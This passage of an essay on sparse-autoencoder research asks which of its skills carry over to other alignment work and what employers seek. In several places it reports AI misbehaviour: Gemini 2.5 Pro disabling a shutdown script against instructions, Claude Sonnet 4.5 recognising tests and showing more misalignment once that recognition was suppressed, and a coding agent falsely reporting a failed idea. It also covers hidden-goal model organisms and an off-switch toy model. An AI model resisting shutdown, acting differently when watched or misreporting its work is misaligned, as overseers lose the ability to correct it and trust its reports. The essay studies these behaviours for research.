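4. **Repeat a published run.** The forum post *BatchTopK* gives settings for the same place in GPT-2 small: 1 billion tokens, a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Start with 6,144 latents and *k* = 32. *Check:* two seeds give nearly the same FVU, and both are close to the published result. The post calls a latent dead after only five silent batches, or 20,480 tokens, so use the same window when comparing dead counts.
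5. **Break the run on purpose.** Train eight small SAEs with one fault each, such as a learning rate ten times too high, first tokens left in, unshuffled data or an L0 of 5. Save the loss curves and histograms under random names. *Check:* a week later, match at least six of the eight to their faults. At Karvonen's prices, eight SAEs cost less than $2.
6. **Interpret twenty random latents.** Write down what each one should and shouldn't fire on before testing it. *Check:* mix in twenty latents from a dictionary with a frozen random decoder, without knowing which is which. If predictions succeed equally often for both, they are not evidence that training found features.
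7. **Publish the settings, the number of runs and the failures.** *Check:* someone else can reproduce the main result from the write-up alone. Any question they have to ask points to something that is missing from it.

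## Which of these skills carry over to other alignment research

The skills used to train, score and interpret a sparse dictionary differ in how useful they are elsewhere in alignment research. It helps to sort them by whether they concern something that exists only in a sparse dictionary and, if not, whether a competent machine-learning engineer from another field would already have them.

| Group | Examples | Where it applies |
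|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the method | AuxK settings, threshold calibration, reading firing-frequency histograms | Sparse dictionaries, whatever model they read |
| General machine learning | Sweeps, memory budgets, diagnosing unused units | Any work that trains networks |
| Habits of evidence | Null baselines, stated ablation baselines, base rates, several seeds | Any work that measures something |

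### Why each skill belongs where it does

The AuxK coefficient of 1/32 sets the weight of a loss on dead latents, so it has no use in a project without latents. Neither does knowing how to turn BatchTopK's selection into a fixed threshold, or that a cluster of latents firing once in two million tokens is a bad sign. Within the method, this knowledge applies to different kinds of model. For example, Simon and colleagues used the same diagnostics on language, vision and protein models.

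The same method of budgeting memory applies to any network. At four 32-bit numbers per parameter, as in the earlier budget, fine-tuning every parameter of a 4-billion-parameter language model takes about 64 GB, not counting activations. Engineers in other fields routinely make this calculation.

They also know the problem of unused units. A vector-quantised autoencoder represents each input by the nearest entry, or code, in a learned list. A code that is never the nearest gets no gradient, much like a dead latent in a TopK dictionary with *k* = 1. A common remedy moves unused codes to the positions of current inputs, which resembles resampling. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Experts that receive few tokens learn little, so the router is unlikely to choose them later.

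Designers of mixture-of-experts models often add a loss that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. Using the same loss in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder would be a mistake, because concepts differ in frequency. A latent for Arabic script, for example, should fire far less often than one for punctuation. An engineer from another field would quickly recognise the problem of unused latents, but might try to fix it with a balancing loss.

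Habits for checking whether a result supports a claim carry over to research that uses other methods. They didn't originate in dictionary learning, but researchers there get many chances to learn them, for example through the ablation baselines and frozen decoders described earlier.

Whether a skill carries over depends partly on how broadly one describes it. Checking for latents that fire on half of all tokens applies only to dictionaries. The general version of that skill, looking at the distribution behind an average, applies everywhere but is too vague to determine what to plot.

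### Four tasks in other fields

The table is about someone whose only research experience is with dictionaries. A *model organism* is a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour.

| Field | Task | Could do at once | Would have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluations | Test whether new training makes a model sabotage its work less often | Estimate the grader's errors, repeat runs, retest the original model | Writing realistic scenarios, noticing when a model recognises a test |
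| Model organisms | Train a hidden goal into a model and see whether an audit finds it | Run sweeps, read activations, audit an unmodified model as a control | Writing the training text, checking that the goal persists |
| Theory | Work out when an agent would leave its off switch alone | Build small numerical cases and vary one assumption at a time | Decision theory, proofs that cover every case |
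| Governance | Draft a rule on how developers report safety tests | Specify sample sizes, baselines and error rates | Who has legal authority, how rules pass and who enforces them |

In the evaluation task, a language model usually decides which transcripts count as sabotage. Suppose it catches a share $r$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If the true rate is $p$, the observed rate is

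$$rp + f(1-p)$$

With $r$ = 90% and $f$ = 5%, a fall in the true rate $p$ from 4% to 1% looks like a fall in the measured rate from 8.4% to 5.9%. Someone used to working with base rates would estimate $r$ and $f$ from a sample of transcripts labeled by people, then solve for $p$.

That correction can't fix an invalid scenario. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misalignment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the model recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. A dictionary researcher would know how to make that change, but would need experience with evaluations to judge whether a model could recognise a scenario as a test.

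An audit should cover model organisms from several training methods, not just one recipe repeated with three seeds. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) reports that how easily researchers can interpret a model organism depends strongly on the training method.

For the theory task, suppose an agent's plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Disabling the off switch and going ahead has an expected value of 1, while leaving the decision to a person who always judges correctly has an expected value of 7. If the person errs with probability $e$, the second value falls to $7 - 13e$, so disabling the switch becomes better once $e$ exceeds about 46%. Anyone who has worked with toy models of superposition could quickly work out how the better choice depends on $e$. Proving what holds for every set of beliefs, or judging whether real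 agents resemble this one, requires other training.

In governance, a draft rule might accept a report of no sabotage in 300 test runs. A dictionary researcher could point out that a model with a true sabotage rate of 1% would pass about 5% of the time. The rest of the task requires knowledge of government and policy. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how governments make policy. It recommends placements in government because much of this can't be learned from reading alone. However, it based its conclusions about governance on only a few interviews.

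### Lessons that moved between kinds of fine-tuning

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether findings carry over between three research areas. All three use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues a model's training on example responses. Conmy also ranked SAE training tricks in 2023.

In alignment training, explaining the reason for a behaviour can make it generalise better. Two researchers tested this in a toy model by training Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to maths questions in a box. With examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the policy, it boxed 94.5%. But a neutral sentence that never mentioned boxes produced 62.5%, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. Without this control, they might have credited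 the full 84-point increase to the stated policy, when the neutral sentence reproduced 52 points of it. Other neutral sentences produced rates as low as 21.5%.

The pair also learned from model organisms that training a model on text written by a different model can damage its abilities. They applied this lesson to an alignment method that trains Qwen3-32B on answers Claude wrote in the spirit of a philosophy of impermanence, mixing 9,963 of these answers with 2,956 of Qwen's own answers to ordinary prompts. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions, and the misbehaviour score averages the rates of murder and exfiltration (smuggling data out) in staged scenarios.

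| Training data | GPQA accuracy | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.40–0.46 |
| Claude's answers | 0.48 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Claude's answers, then Qwen's own | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Both, mixed from the start | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Mixing the data preserved both the model's accuracy and the new behaviour. Adding Qwen's answers afterwards restored accuracy but undid the behaviour. The third row comes from a separate earlier run, so only the direction of that difference is reliable. When Claude Sonnet wrote the ordinary answers instead, accuracy didn't recover, which suggests it matters who wrote them. A Harvard student project, *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, found preliminary evidence of the same pattern in a different setting.

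The last lesson, also from model organisms, was to check whether a trained behaviour survives later harmless training. Two released versions of Qwen3-32B had learned the impermanence philosophy. One had first gone through *midtraining* on documents that, according to Anthropic, teach a model what its specification requires and why. During further training on ordinary answers, the version without midtraining lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, compared with 39% for the midtrained version. Each figure comes from a single run.

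These lessons carried over because the three areas share a procedure. In each, researchers choose example responses and adjust the same kind of weights to make those responses more likely, so they can all follow advice like "mix in the model's own answers." "Raise the sparsity coefficient slowly" has no equivalent in fine-tuning. Shared procedure seems to matter more than shared subject. For example, advice about dead latents applies to a dictionary for a protein model, but not to fine-tuning the language model whose activations a dictionary is trained on.

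The study is a limited test of transfer. De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that the areas already share methods and often authors, and that perhaps none of the results are particularly surprising. They chose three promising lessons, so the study doesn't show how often a typical lesson would transfer. It also tests only the transfer of findings and doesn't measure whether a person trained in one area does better work in another.

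Their measurements are better evidence that careful checking matters outside dictionary work. An early grader counted about twice as many murders as it should have, and its error differed between models. In another comparison, a gap of 0.083 in misbehaviour shrank to 0.002 when the pair measured both models in the same session. With their usual 300 trials for each kind of misbehaviour, sampling error on such a gap is at most about 0.03, so the original gap would have passed a standard significance test. They now try to measure models in the same session, or else retest the original model in each session.

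### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and the negative results described earlier contributed to the change. It now chooses a goal that matters for safety, finds a *proxy task* that measures progress towards that goal on current models, and tries simple methods first.

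The team stopped using the curve of reconstruction error against sparsity as its main measure of progress. It kept much of its other expertise, including working with activations, investigating a single behaviour in depth, and testing competing explanations. In *activation patching*, researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another. Google DeepMind compares designing a careful patching experiment with choosing a precise edit to a prompt. Both require changing one thing while controlling for everything else.

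One study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour needed no dictionary or access to activations. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

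SAEs kept a smaller role as a way to find things nobody thought to look for. In a companion post, Google DeepMind lists them among tools for generating hypotheses. It cites a project that ran other models' chat responses through an open model with SAEs and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told 80,000 Hours about another case, in which Anthropic researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked several teams to find it. On one team with an SAE, the member in New York found the goal before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. The test was easier than a real audit because the teams also had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents.

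Several SAE researchers have moved to other alignment research. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the December announcement as the work of a group including Conmy, Engels and Rajamanoharan, who had all published work on SAEs. By June 2026, Conmy and Engels were writing with Nanda about how fine-tuning shapes Gemini's safety properties.

This shows that experienced dictionary researchers can move to other work within a couple of years, but not that working on dictionaries prepared them for it. They were strong researchers before the change and had access to frontier models, and nobody has compared them with similar people who spent 2024 on something else.

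### What employers ask for

Hiring surveys give some idea of how employers value general and specialised skills, though they don't cover dictionary training. MATS describes research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, as perhaps the most essential and elusive skill. BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* draws on input from more than ten hiring managers, whose main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations most often recommended broad courses and fellowships as ways for candidates to build skills.

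Employers also advertise for combinations of skills. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was the most common skill (43% of advertisements). Research combined with policy appeared in 11.3%, and research with software engineering in 9.9%. At AI companies, information security (48.7%) was more common than research (37.1%). These categories are too broad to show demand for interpretability, and the board excludes jobs that organisations fill privately.

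Specialised knowledge still matters for getting started. In an earlier MATS survey from 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues divided researchers into types, including *Iterators*, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results. They estimated that an Iterator from outside AI safety could need six months or more of training. A dictionary researcher has probably done some of that training already, but would need to learn the new area's methods.

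Knowing particular settings may also become less valuable. Organisations told MATS that they expect to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. They expect judgement and the ability to check AI's work to become more valuable. The coding agent that worked on SynthSAEBench, for example, falsely reported that an idea had failed, the kind of error such checks are meant to catch.

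### Whether depth in one method teaches judgement

Sorting skills in this way may underrate specialisation. Someone who has spent two years on one method has made mistakes with its settings and seen many promising results turn out to be wrong. Even if those settings are useless in another field, the experience may have taught them to spot suspicious results there.

In one run of the fine-tuning study, for example, the model trained only on Claude's answers scored 50.5% on GPQA, compared with about 70% for the original. It gave a readable answer to only 71% of the questions, while the original answered 98%. The trained model also did worse than the original on the same questions, so missing answers don't explain the whole drop. Dividing each score by the share answered hides this difference, giving about 71% for both models, because the trained model tended to leave the harder questions unanswered.

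A dictionary-learning researcher may have encountered this error in another form, when averaging a latent's BatchTopK threshold over only the batches in which it fired. Both averages leave out the cases that would have changed them. Someone who has made one mistake would plausibly spot the other, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Nanda's experience also suggests that depth alone isn't enough. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says he didn't learn much during the first half of 2024, when his team was improving SAE reconstruction scores, and learned more once the team tested what SAEs could do. People develop good judgement by finding out whether they were right, which they often can't do from reconstruction scores. Someone who spends two years improving those scores might mainly learn how to improve them, rather than skills that carry over to other research.

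Google DeepMind reports that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity and uses measurable tasks mainly to check its findings at the end. A commenter on the announcement argues that focusing on foreseeable impact steers researchers away from important discoveries. Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to excellent research taste and early access to new models. The team may have developed that taste by working in depth, but it may also have had it beforehand.

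To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people with similar general experience to six months of either dictionary work or other machine-learning research, with equally good supervision. Everyone would then review ten evaluation reports from a field new to both groups, each with one planted error, such as a biased grader or a missing control. Some errors would resemble common dictionary mistakes and others would not. If scores have a standard deviation of two errors, detecting an average difference of 1.5 errors with 80% probability would take about 28 people per group.

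If the dictionary group found more errors of both kinds, that would be evidence that deep experience with this method teaches general judgement. If it found more of only the familiar errors, that would suggest that people carry over warnings about specific errors. If the groups did equally well, dictionary work might still teach judgement, but no better than other machine-learning research.
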